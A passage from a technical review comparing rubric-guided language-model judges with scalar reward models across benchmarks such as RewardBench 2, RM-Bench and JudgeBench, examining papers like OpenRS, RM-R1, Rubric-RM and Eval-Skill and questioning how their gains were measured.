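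They blame Precise IF for most of the small judge's gap to the large one. Precise IF does have the largest gap, at 46.6 points, but they don't mention the 32.6-point gap on Focus.

The treatment of ties matters even more for this comparison than for the headline result, because the small judge returns ties 26.9% of the time on RewardBench 2 and 28.3% on the Chinese votes. If OpenRS's accuracy excludes ties, which seems likely from its numbers, giving half credit for each tie would lower the small judge's average from 82.6% to about 76.9%, just below the Qwen scorer's 77.6%. The judge would still lead by about 13 points on JudgeBench and 3 on RM-Bench, but would trail by about 10 on each of the other two benchmarks.

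### RM-R1 and CDRRM against older scorers

Chen and colleagues compared RM-R1 with scorers on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. *CDRRM* covers the same three benchmarks with a different rubric method. It makes its training rubrics with a large model, Qwen3-235B, which first describes each response in a labelled pair separately and supports every remark with a quotation. The model then condenses the contrast between the two descriptions into a short rubric that explains the label. A small model learns from 3,000 of these rubrics to write new ones for unlabelled pairs. CDRRM's judge is either a language model without fine-tuning or one fine-tuned on another 3,000 examples.

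| Judge | Results from | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer: INF-ORM, 70B | Chen and colleagues | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| Scorer: Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | Chen and colleagues | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| RM-R1, Qwen 7B | Chen and colleagues | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1, Qwen 32B | Chen and colleagues | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
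| RM-R1, DeepSeek 32B | Chen and colleagues | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| Scorer: INF-ORM, 70B | *CDRRM* | 95.1 | 70.9 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| CDRRM, 8B, untrained judge | *CDRRM* | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| CDRRM, 14B, trained judge | *CDRRM* | 92.8 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 88.3 |

The RMB columns differ because the *CDRRM* figures cover only pairs, while Chen and colleagues also count the harder items, where the judge picks the best response from a list. The models rank in much the same order in both sets of results. INF-ORM wins on RewardBench, where scalar models have scored near the maximum for years, and the larger rubric judges win clearly on RM-Bench. Size also matters, since the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 has a lower average than the 8-billion-parameter scalar model.

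The *CDRRM* paper emphasizes its results on the hard cells of RM-Bench, where the worse response is the more elaborate one. CDRRM scores between 81.0% and 83.4% on them, while the best scalar reward model in the comparison, SteerLM-RM-70B, scores 54.3%. But SteerLM-RM-70B also gets only 48.3% on the easy cells and 54.9% on the normal ones, so it is close to guessing on all three, and its score on the hard cells doesn't represent what a good scalar reward model can do.

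Neither comparison includes Skywork-Reward-V2. In Jia and colleagues' table, its Llama version reaches 86.5% on the hard cells and 92.8% on RM-Bench overall, 5.2 points above the best CDRRM result and 8.9 above the best RM-R1 result. Chen and colleagues released their paper before Skywork-Reward-V2 came out, so they could hardly have tested it. *CDRRM*, however, appeared in 2026, and its claim to a new state of the art holds only against the models in its own table.

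### What raised scorers in 2025

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Chris Yuhao Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the basic design of its predecessor and mainly changes the data. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier scorers did badly because preference datasets were narrow, had synthetic labels or lacked proper quality control. They collected about 40 million preference pairs and trained on a curated 26 million, compared with about 80,000 pairs in the earlier Skywork preference collection.

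Nobody can check 26 million pairs by hand, so people verified the labels on a much smaller set, and language models used this guidance to label and filter the rest.

Between the last first-generation scorer in the series and a V2 scorer with the same Llama backbone, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, from 62.2% to 79.6% on the Chinese votes, from 72.1% to 92.8% on RM-Bench and from 62.9% to 80.0% on JudgeBench. Each gain is larger than the 5-point average lead OpenRS has in either of its comparisons. But these results don't separate the effect of more data from that of better labels, and some training details may also have changed.

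The curation also makes the distinction between scorers and language-model judges less clear. Language models helped choose the scorer's training pairs, so the scorer partly reproduces many written judgments, but faster. Its success therefore doesn't show that written judging is useless.

It is less certain whether the improvement carries over to new material. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba built two private test sets from real user queries, one for question answering and one for writing, each with 1,000 queries and human labels. On question answering, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 64.0%, below two older scalar reward models. OpenRS scores 74.4% with its largest judge, and the Qwen version of RM-R1-32B scores 73.1%. On writing, Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 76.3%, OpenRS 82.9% and RM-R1 84.3%.

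This is some of the best evidence for language-model judges, since people chose the winners and scorer developers can't have trained on the data. With half credit for ties, OpenRS would still lead the scorer by about 5 points on question answering, but by less than 2 on writing. RM-R1 always picks a winner, so its lead doesn't need this correction. However, outsiders can't inspect these test sets, and Jia and colleagues describe the evaluation as unfinished and decline to draw conclusions from it.

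### Is a single number a bottleneck?

Jia and colleagues argue that scalar reward models are limited by their design because they compress the many qualities people care about, such as accuracy, tone and brevity, into one number. In the researchers' view, this creates an information bottleneck, and the models can't change how much weight each quality gets to suit the pair being compared.

The second part of the argument goes too far. A scorer reads the prompt together with the response, so it can weight the same qualities differently for different prompts. Suppose response A earns 3 for accuracy and 1 for style, and response B earns 1 for accuracy and 3 for style. For a question about a drug dose, a scorer might give accuracy a weight of 5 and style a weight of 1:

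A: 5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 16

B: 5 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 8

For a birthday poem, the scorer might reverse the weights, and B would win 16 to 8. A real scorer doesn't contain such a simple formula, but it can learn a function that behaves this way.

A single score loses some information about preferences. If half of all users prefer A because it is thorough and the other half prefer B because it is short, the two responses may get equal scores, just like two responses that everyone finds equally good. Scores also can't represent cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. But these benchmarks can hardly test either limitation, because nearly every item has a good response and one or more worse ones, and it is always possible to give the good one the highest score.

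OpenRS also ends with one number, the weighted average of its verdicts on the criteria. Jia and colleagues point out that it compresses its judgment into that number only after the judge has compared the responses and written down its reasons. This makes the verdict easier to inspect, and should also make it more accurate if early compression is what limits scorers' accuracy.

Skywork-Reward-V2 counts against that explanation. In 2024, the best scalar reward model on RM-Bench got only 46.6% of the hard cells right. The Llama version of V2 gets 86.5%, and OpenRS with its largest judge gets 87.4%. V2 still outputs a single score, so that format can't have caused most of the earlier failure to tell substance from style.

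A better explanation for the remaining gap is that a scalar reward model scores the text in a single pass, whereas a language-model judge can write out a calculation and correct mistakes before giving its verdict. Chen and colleagues came close to isolating this effect by training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same data as RM-R1 to give only the verdict, with no reasoning. It averaged 77.4%, compared with 81.2% for RM-R1. RM-R1's lead was 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB.

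The verdict-only judge differs from a scalar reward model in that it reads both responses together and answers with a letter. Like a scalar model, though, it doesn't write out its reasoning before deciding, and it lost to the rubric-guided judge. The largest difference came on RMB, which is a little surprising because RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness and isn't mainly about maths. RMB's labels come from a language model, and a judge that writes out a comparison may simply agree more with another model that judges in words.

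In a separate test with a 14-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues improved the judge's accuracy by raising its output limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). They raised the limit in training as well, so the gain doesn't come only from longer reasoning at test time. A scalar reward model has no comparable way to use more computation on a harder pair.

### Long responses

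If judging well depended only on having room to work through a response, language-model judges should do best on long responses, where there is more to check. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested more than 20 models on responses averaging about 3,000 tokens. In four subsets (question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat and writing), the model must find the one good response among four. The fifth subset, reasoning, pairs correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems.

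The leading models are nearly tied overall. The 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model, comes first with 74.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 74.6%. Claude Opus 4 and a 70-billion-parameter scalar reward model both score 74.4%. A 0.3-point lead is not meaningful on a benchmark of this size, but it is still remarkable that such a small model keeps up with large commercial ones.

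Its scores are uneven, however. It gets 87.5% on question answering, where most of the other models score below 62%, and 57.3% on answers based on retrieved documents, where most score about 70% or more. The 8-billion-parameter version shows the same reversal. The columns for these two tasks may have been switched for both models. Switching them back would bring their scores closer to the other models' and hardly change the overall score.

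On the reasoning subset, Gemini 2.5 Flash leads with 90.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4 with 80.1%. Most scorers are near 70%. Huang and colleagues conclude that scorers are limited to about that level because, without written reasoning, they can rely only on statistical features. But the 3-billion-parameter scorer reaches 78.7%, slightly more than GPT-4.1, so 70% isn't a fixed limit. Most of the language-model judges' advantage here comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

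These judges had no rubric, so the benchmark compares scorers with plain LLM judges. The labels do come from a rubric procedure, except on reasoning. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen response beat all three others. High agreement with these labels shows that a scorer can match rubric-based judgments without access to the rubric, but not that human readers would agree. The chosen responses are also longer on average in every subset, which helps any judge that favours length.

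Huang and colleagues then planted false or harmful statements in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o found fewer of them as the responses grew longer, and it missed more in the middle than at the beginning or end. An older Skywork scorer was less affected by length but did best when the error came near the end. Because the test covered only one judge and one scorer, the results may reflect these two models more than general differences between judges and scorers. Still, it isn't clear that a rubric would help GPT-4o here, because a judge has to detect a false statement before it can apply a criterion about accuracy.

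### Solving the problem or following the rubric?

Rubric judges lead most clearly on questions with a correct answer, perhaps because they solve the problem. RM-R1's results on RM-Bench suggest this. The table compares the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM scorer with two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1. Only the Qwen version's instructions mention rubrics.

| RM-Bench domain | INF-ORM scorer (%) | RM-R1, Qwen (%) | RM-R1, DeepSeek (%) |
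|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 66.3 | 75.3 | 74.2 |
| Maths | 65.6 | 80.2 | 91.8 |
| Code | 56.8 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Safety | 94.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 |

The DeepSeek version beats the scorer by 13 points on average, and maths and code account for 84% of that lead. It also beats the Qwen version in both domains, even without being prompted for a rubric. Its backbone had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 800,000 examples, while the Qwen version's distillation used fewer than 9,000. Training on problem solving seems to have mattered far more than rubrics in these two domains.

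Chen and colleagues' ablation more directly separates the effect of rubrics from that of reinforcement learning. On the reasoning section of RewardBench, an untrained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 86.3%. Reinforcement learning without rubrics raised this to 94.4%. Repeating the training with instructions to write a rubric for every prompt did not improve the score, which was 94.2%. It rose to 96.3% only when the judge sorted the prompts and solved the reasoning problems itself. These are single training runs, but only a large benefit from rubrics that the runs missed would change the conclusion. Chen and colleagues suggest that general criteria may help less on such tasks than checking the responses against the judge's own solution.

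The evidence for OpenRS is indirect because Jia and colleagues report no result for the same judges without a rubric. On JudgeBench, the Qwen3-8B rubric judge beats the scorer with the same backbone by 23.2 points on reasoning and 20.2 on general knowledge, but by 9.7 on maths and 6.2 on coding. The scorer already gets 82.1% on maths, so there was less to gain there, although one might expect maths to show the largest gain if working through the problem explains the judge's lead. The Llama scorer gets 89.3% on maths and OpenRS with its largest judge gets 86.4%, a difference of one or two of the 56 pairs.

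RationaleRM gives a rough idea of what a language-model judge can do on these questions without OpenRS's rubrics. Its backbone is closely related to that of the 30-billion-parameter OpenRS judge. On JudgeBench's reasoning pairs, RationaleRM scores 89.8% and OpenRS 89.0%, both far above the scorers. RationaleRM is much better than OpenRS on coding and much worse on general knowledge. The comparison isn't clean, because RationaleRM was trained as a judge and OpenRS wasn't, but OpenRS's rubrics don't seem necessary for a high score, at least on the reasoning pairs.

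Having a rubric is also not enough. Jia and colleagues ran Auto-Rubric, which uses general criteria derived from preference data, with the 235-billion-parameter judge, and it scored 74.3% on JudgeBench. The pointwise version of OpenRS scored 90.9% with the same judge. Auto-Rubric also scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter Llama scorer on both benchmarks where they tested it. The procedure around the rubric matters, perhaps because OpenRS has the judge identify facts that a response must not get wrong, which pushes the judge to work out the answer first.

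In practice, the effect of the rubric is hard to separate from the effect of the judge solving the problem itself. Measuring each would require running one judge on the same pairs with only a rubric, with only its own solution, with both, and with neither. Chen and colleagues' ablation comes closest, but its final version solves the reasoning problems instead of using a rubric on them, so it doesn't test the two together.

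## Does a rubric improve on the same judge without one?

Measuring what a rubric adds requires having the same model judge the same pairs with and without it. Three recent papers come close to this test. Their average results differ on whether the rubric helps, partly because the papers cover different kinds of task.

### A prompted judge with and without criteria

Tianci Liu and colleagues had Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judge each pair, first directly and then with a rubric that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini had written. The average over ten test sets rose from 64.9% to 71.3% with the rubric.

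| Test set | No rubric (%) | With rubric (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 89.6 | 79.6 | −10.0 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 71.2 | 79.2 | +8.0 |
| FollowBench | 81.7 | 83.2 | +1.5 |
| PPE-IFEval | 59.2 | 61.0 | +1.8 |
| InfoBench | 72.9 | 82.2 | +9.3 |
| IFBench | 60.4 | 66.2 | +5.8 |
| RM-Bench, Chat | 67.2 | 67.9 | +0.7 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise IF | 13.2 | 42.5 | +29.3 |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 63.4 | 79.6 | +16.2 |
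| HelpSteer3 | 70.3 | 71.4 | +1.1 |

Precise IF and Focus account for 71% of the gain. Over the other eight sets, the rubric adds only 2.3 points on average.

The judge's 13.2% on Precise IF without a rubric is close to the 12.5% expected from guessing in three comparisons, so Liu and colleagues probably required the good response to beat each of the three bad ones separately. That rule magnifies differences in accuracy per comparison. If errors are independent, the rubric raised that accuracy from about 51% to 75% on Precise IF, which is still a large improvement, and from 86% to 93% on Focus.

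The rubric raises accuracy on Chat Hard and lowers it on Chat. Over the 814 pairs in both sections, accuracy is almost unchanged, at 79.3% without the rubric and 79.4% with it. A rubric may make the judge less sensitive to polish. That would hurt on Chat and help on Chat Hard, where the more polished answer is often the wrong one.

Some of the gain may also come from having a second model, GPT-4.1-Mini, work out what the prompt demands, whatever form that interpretation takes. Having Gemini write its own rubric would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

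### Did the training help, or the rubric?

Liu and colleagues also had an untrained Qwen3-8B write rubrics and judge with them. It averaged 57.7%, against 70.1% for Rubric-RM-8B, which uses two trained copies of the same model. They credit the 12.4-point gain to the quality of their rubrics, but they also trained the judge, and they report no score for Qwen3-8B without a rubric.

Yue and colleagues tested the untrained models and Rubric-RM's trained judges, each without a rubric and with one from Rubric-RM's own rubric generator.

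| Judge | RewardBench 2, no rubric (%) | RewardBench 2, with rubric (%) | RewardBench, no rubric (%) | RewardBench, with rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 55.8 | 47.6 | 80.4 | 74.3 |
| Rubric-RM-4B judge | 56.5 | 51.3 | 78.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.0 | 51.3 | 82.4 | 75.1 |
| Rubric-RM-8B judge | 55.9 | 54.4 | 81.4 | 76.9 |

The rubric lowers accuracy in every row, on both benchmarks. Training makes little difference without a rubric. With a rubric, training raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points on RewardBench 2, but the trained model still scores below the untrained model without a rubric.

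Yue and colleagues tested Rubric-RM in a slightly different setting from the one it was built for. They gave all judges a common prompt, so Rubric-RM's judge didn't get its usual instructions about a gatekeeper criterion. On RewardBench 2, it also judged four responses at once, although it was trained to compare two. The four-way format can't explain the result, because RewardBench uses pairs and the loss there is at least as large at both model sizes.

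The common prompt doesn't seem to have badly hurt Rubric-RM either. The full 8-billion-parameter system scored 74.2% on Chat Hard in the rerun and 74.1% in the original paper, and it did better than originally reported on Chat, Precise IF and Focus. The 4-billion-parameter system's drop on RM-Bench's chat part, from 62.6% in the original to 48.1%, does look wrong, so its RM-Bench scores in the rerun are best ignored.

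### Safety accounts for most of the loss

The rubric lowers both judges' scores on the Safety sections of RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The 4-billion-parameter judge drops from 73.1% to 46.7% on RewardBench Safety and from 52.5% to 34.3% on RewardBench 2 Safety. The larger judge drops from 76.6% to 57.7% on the first and from 45.6% to 37.2% on the second. On the remaining sections, the rubric changes the larger judge's average by less than half a point on either benchmark. The smaller judge's average falls by 0.6 points on RewardBench and 1.9 on RewardBench 2.

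Rubric-RM's hard rules probably explain this. For the prompt about a homemade tattoo gun, one rule could be "The response explains how to build the device" (an invented example). The correct response declines and so breaks this rule, while any response that gives instructions passes. A judge that always preferred compliance would get about a third of RewardBench's Safety pairs right, and one that guessed would get half. The smaller judge's 46.7% lies between the two, which fits this explanation.

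Liu and colleagues could not have seen this in their own results. They report Chat and Chat Hard from RewardBench but not Safety or Reasoning, only Precise IF and Focus from RewardBench 2, and only the chat part of RM-Bench. They give no reason, and may simply have been interested in instruction-following. But the selection makes the method look better. In the rerun, the rubric raises the 8-billion-parameter judge's score by an average of 1.5 points on the four RewardBench and RewardBench 2 subsets that Liu and colleagues report, and lowers it by an average of 6.3 on the five others that Yue and colleagues tested.

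Yue and colleagues say the problem is that the rubric writer never sees the responses, so it can miss the point on which they differ or insist on surface requirements that don't matter for them. To check, they took 200 wrong verdicts from each RewardBench 2 subset and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, classify the cause of each. The most common faults in the rubrics were missing criteria (34.2% of cases) and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid (24.1%). These cases came from an untrained Qwen3-8B using its own rubrics, so they provide little direct evidence about Rubric-RM. The sample also contains only wrong verdicts, and the judge might have made some of the same mistakes without a rubric.

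Rubrics from a stronger model restore the judge's average score, but they still help in some categories and hurt in others. With rubrics from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-8B scores 57.0% on RewardBench 2 and 82.7% on RewardBench, practically the same as without a rubric. Precise IF rises by 11 points and Chat Hard by 7, while Safety in RewardBench 2 falls by 16. Yue and colleagues also told the judge to treat the rubric as only an AI-generated reference, but the rubric still misled it.

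### Rubric-RM and the reasoning judges

The main claim in *OpenRubrics* is an 8.4% improvement over judges of similar size. This figure is Rubric-RM-8B's lead, in percentage points, over the best 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The last column of the table comes from the rerun by Yue and colleagues and covers all four sections of RewardBench.

| Judge | Average of ten sets (%) | HelpSteer3 (%) | Full RewardBench, rerun (%) |
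|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | 53.8 | 60.2 | not tested |
| RRM-7B | 57.8 | 62.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-R1-7B, DeepSeek | 59.4 | 62.6 | 77.5 |
| RM-R1-7B, Qwen | 61.7 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| Rubric-RM-4B | 68.4 | 64.7 | 71.7 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 70.1 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| RM-R1-14B, Qwen | 69.9 | 74.8 | not tested |
| RM-R1-14B, DeepSeek | 71.7 | 74.6 | not tested |

On the ten selected sets, Rubric-RM-8B scores about as well as reasoning judges almost twice its size, and the 4-billion-parameter version outscores every 7-billion-parameter rival. This lead does not hold on the full RewardBench, where RRM-7B scores three points higher than Rubric-RM-8B and the two small RM-R1 models score about the same as Rubric-RM-8B.

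Rubric-RM also benefits from a newer backbone, Qwen3, while the Qwen version of RM-R1 uses Qwen2.5. In the rerun, an untrained Qwen3-8B without a rubric scores 57.0% on RewardBench 2, while the three 7-billion-parameter reasoning judges score between 43.1% and 47.3%. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore come from a better starting model.

Rubric-RM does best on prompts that state their requirements. It beats both 14-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 on PPE-IFEval, IFBench and Precise IF. On HelpSteer3, where human annotators chose the better response, it scores more than seven points below them and also loses to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite without a rubric (70.3%). On the chat part of RM-Bench, it scores 65.7%, against 73.2% for the Qwen version of RM-R1. Larger models may do better on these two benchmarks because they contain more knowledge, but they still scored lower on the first three.

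This comparison includes no scalar reward models. Liu and colleagues write that the FollowBench and InfoBench results show rubrics capturing constraints better than scalar models, but the beaten baselines they name are JudgeLRM and RRM. Both write out their reasoning, so beating them doesn't support the claim. Liu and colleagues could have tested the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model they had already used to label part of their training data. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, it scored 66.2% on Precise IF and 98.4% on Focus. Rubric-RM-8B scored 34.4% and 82.2% in its own paper, and 43.9% and 85.0% in the rerun, where it only had to pick the best of four responses.

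### One guide for each kind of task

Yue and colleagues propose Eval-Skill, a method for producing a reusable guide, or skill, for each type of task to replace the rubric for each prompt. A skill has a workflow, which sets out what the judge should check and in what order, and usually a list of principles for particular situations. Unlike a plain list of criteria, it can contain conditions. Under the skill for factual questions, for example, the judge must eliminate responses with major errors before considering anything else, and must not mark down a safe refusal as evasive.

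The method builds each skill from labelled examples, usually 100 per subset:

1. The judge tries the examples several times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash studies the results in small batches, together with the correct answers, and drafts a workflow for each batch.
2. From these drafts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes five different workflows for the whole subset. The two that give the highest accuracy on the examples go forward, along with a merger of the two.
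3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds principles to each of the three by looking at further attempts, then merges and reshuffles them into several complete skills.
4. The version with the highest accuracy on the examples becomes the skill. This can be one of the bare workflows, if it beats the longer versions.

The judge then uses the skill on the remaining prompts without any new text having to be written for each one. Qwen3-8B rises from 57.0% to 70.5% on RewardBench 2, from 82.4% to 87.0% on RewardBench and from 71.9% to 77.3% on RM-Bench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself rises from 68.3% to 86.8% on RewardBench 2. (One figure in the main results is almost certainly a misprint. The 89.9% on Precise IF for a trained judge with a skill fits the printed average only if it is 58.9%.)

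These gains can't be compared fairly with those from rubrics, because Eval-Skill learns from labelled examples from the same subset it is tested on, and the judge gets the right skill for each subset. A rubric writer that sees one prompt at a time doesn't have those examples to learn from. In RewardBench 2's Safety subset, where Qwen3-8B goes from 69.6% to 93.3%, a hundred examples are plenty to learn that refusals are preferred.

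The gains shrink or reverse when the skill is poorly matched to the task. With the skill for Focus, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Factuality falls from 52% to roughly 41%. A single skill for all of JudgeBench, which mixes four subjects, does not improve the two small Qwen models' accuracy. The results show that written guidance can raise a judge's accuracy considerably. OpenRS also tunes its guideline on labelled pairs, so in both cases the guidance that works best has already been tested against the labels.

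### Rubrics written from sample answers

A rubric writer can also learn what responses to a prompt might look like without seeing the two being compared. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave the rubric writer eight sample answers to the same prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges, and each wrote its own rubrics.

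| Method | GPT-4o, JudgeBench (%) | GPT-4o, PPE votes (%) | Llama, JudgeBench (%) | Llama, PPE votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric from prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined rubric, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined rubric, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

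Simple rubrics written from the prompt alone lower accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Part of that loss may come from the scoring format. A judge without a rubric picks the winner directly, while a judge with one answers yes or no to each criterion for each response separately, and the response with the higher weighted total wins. Two similar answers to a maths question can easily pass the same seven criteria and tie. Accuracy below 50% on a two-way choice suggests that such ties count as errors. If a quarter of the JudgeBench pairs were ties, giving them half credit would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 42.9% to 55.4%, almost exactly its score without a rubric.

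Shen and colleagues refine the rubric in a loop. Whenever more than two of the eight sample answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers satisfy can't separate them. "Explains the method" might become "justifies each step" and "checks the result" (invented examples). The model drops criteria that repeat others and any that favour an answer from the small Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is usually better. The loop ends after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

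They justify the longer lists with an upper bound on the chance of a wrong verdict. In the simplest case, with m equally good criteria, it is:

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Here μ is how strongly each criterion favours the better response on average, σ² is the variance of its errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different criteria. The quantity m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) acts as an effective number of criteria. If errors are independent (ρ = 0), going from 7 criteria to 20 raises it from 7 to 20. With ρ = 0.3, it rises only from 2.5 to 3.0, so adding criteria with correlated errors helps little. The argument also assumes that every criterion favours the better response on average (μ > 0), which is not true of a rule that penalises safe refusals.

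The final weighting reduces the influence of overlapping criteria. Suppose two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both. With equal weights, the overlapping pair has two votes against one. Shen and colleagues' method gives weights of about 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so the pair has 1.5 votes. This weighting improves accuracy by 2.5 to 4 points over equal weights. Some of that gain could again come from having fewer ties, since ties are less likely when the weights aren't whole numbers.

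The largest gain, 17.7 points for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, depends heavily on which models wrote the sample answers. With samples from GPT-4o alone, the refined rubric reaches 62.3%, not 73.3%. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets wrong, so Gemini's answers can include solutions that GPT-4o wouldn't have found. A rubric based on them may contain the correct result, or hints of it. Giving the plain judge the same eight answers and no rubric would have separated the effect of the rubric from the effect of the answers, but Shen and colleagues did not try that. The 6.7-point gain with GPT-4o's own samples is less than twice the standard error on 350 pairs.

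The PPE results are more convincing evidence for refinement because Shen and colleagues used 10,200 user votes, so the sampling error is less than a point, and because many of the prompts have no single correct answer to leak. Simple rubrics with sample answers still lost to the plain judge, by 2.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.0 for Llama. Refined rubrics beat it by 6.6 and 4.0 points.

### Several roles instead of one

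In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspect that a single rubric writer overlooks whole aspects of quality. They ask the same model to write criteria in five roles: a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, the model sees the prompt and one sample answer, and writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A program then pools the criteria and removes exact duplicates.

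In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The ordinary rubric rewards a response that "lists all NASDAQ-listed companies", which is hardly possible in a chat. With the five-role rubric, the judge checks whether the response admits that the request is impractical and narrows the scope. This is much like the problem with refusals, because the ordinary rubric assumes the request should be met as written and penalises a response that questions it.

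With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as both writer and judge, the five roles score 74.5% on RewardBench 2, 74.8% on JudgeBench and 57.8% on PPE. A single writer scores 64.4%, 67.8% and 52.8% with a sample answer, and 52.3%, 56.5% and 43.3% without one. The extra criteria alone don't explain the improvement. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Fu and colleagues raised JudgeBench accuracy from 40.9% to 45.1% by running a single writer five times, but the five roles reached 55.1%. Repeated runs may produce many near-copies, though, so the single writer probably still had fewer distinct criteria.

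Fu and colleagues compare rubrics only with other rubrics, so their results can't show that five roles are better than no rubric. There is some reason to doubt that they are. The judge scores each response separately on yes-or-no items, as in Shen and colleagues' work, and the 3-billion-parameter model gets 31.2% on PPE with the simplest rubric, far below chance. Longer weighted lists would raise such scores just by breaking ties. Even the best PPE result, 57.8%, is well below the 67.1% that GPT-4o scored without a rubric in Shen and colleagues' tests, although the judges differ and the two teams may have used different parts of PPE.

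### Which tasks benefit

Yue and colleagues' detailed results give the broadest evidence by task type. They tested eight judges with and without a rubric written from the prompt. Five were general models using their own rubrics: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B with and without long reasoning, the newer Qwen3.6-35B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other three were the two Rubric-RM models and Rubric-ARM-8B, whose rubric writer and judge Ran Xu and colleagues train alternately. The table shows the average change across all eight judges.

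| Subset | What the judge has to recognise | Test prompts | Average change (points) | Judges that gained | Judges that lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise IF | Obedience to an exact instruction | 60 | +4.8 | 6 | 1 |
| Chat Hard | Polished answers that miss the prompt | 356 | +1.6 | 6 | 2 |
| Math | A correct solution | 83 | −0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Reasoning | Correct maths and working code | about 1,330 | −0.6 | 3 | 5 |
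| Focus | An answer to the question as asked | 395 | −0.7 | 2 | 6 |
| Chat | The generally better answer | 258 | −2.3 | 0 | 8 |
| Factuality | A false statement | 375 | −5.4 | 0 | 8 |
| Safety, RewardBench | When to refuse | 640 | −16.3 | 0 | 8 |
| Safety, RewardBench 2 | When to refuse | 350 | −18.1 | 0 | 8 |

Seven of the eight judges are Qwen models or built on them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Precise IF estimate also uses only 60 prompts. But the gain there is consistent with the much larger gain for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and with the results on InfoBench and IFBench. A rubric helps when the prompt states a requirement that the judge would otherwise overlook.

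For maths and code, a rubric makes almost no difference, since the judge still has to find the mistake itself. The judge has to do this for factual questions too, but there the rubric does harm, perhaps because its items on structure, tone and completeness draw attention away from the one false detail. The effect on Focus is unclear, since Gemini gained 16 points but these judges lost slightly, possibly because a judge that sees all four responses at once can tell without a rubric which ones have drifted from the question.

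Simple rubrics help little on matters of taste. Gemini gained 1.1 points on HelpSteer3, and both judges tested by Shen and colleagues lost accuracy on the PPE votes until the criteria were refined.

Rubrics do far less harm on safety prompts when the judge is strong. On the RewardBench 2 safety subset, Qwen3-4B loses 38 points and Qwen3.6-35B loses 4. The harm seems to come from writing the rubric without seeing the responses, rather than from rubrics themselves. Qwen3-8B scores 69.6% on that subset with no rubric and 41.1% with one it wrote from the prompt. In OpenRS, where the same model sees both responses and sets its red lines first, it scores 88.5%. That figure probably leaves out ties and benefits from a guideline tuned on labels, but the tie rule alone can't explain a 47-point gap.

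## Do errors come from the rubric or from how it is applied?

A rubric-guided judge can pick the wrong response because its rubric leaves out what matters, or because it misapplies a good rubric. Giving the judge a human-written rubric helps separate these causes, since the errors that remain can't come from a badly generated rubric. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *RubricBench*, a set of 1,147 response pairs with human-written rubrics.

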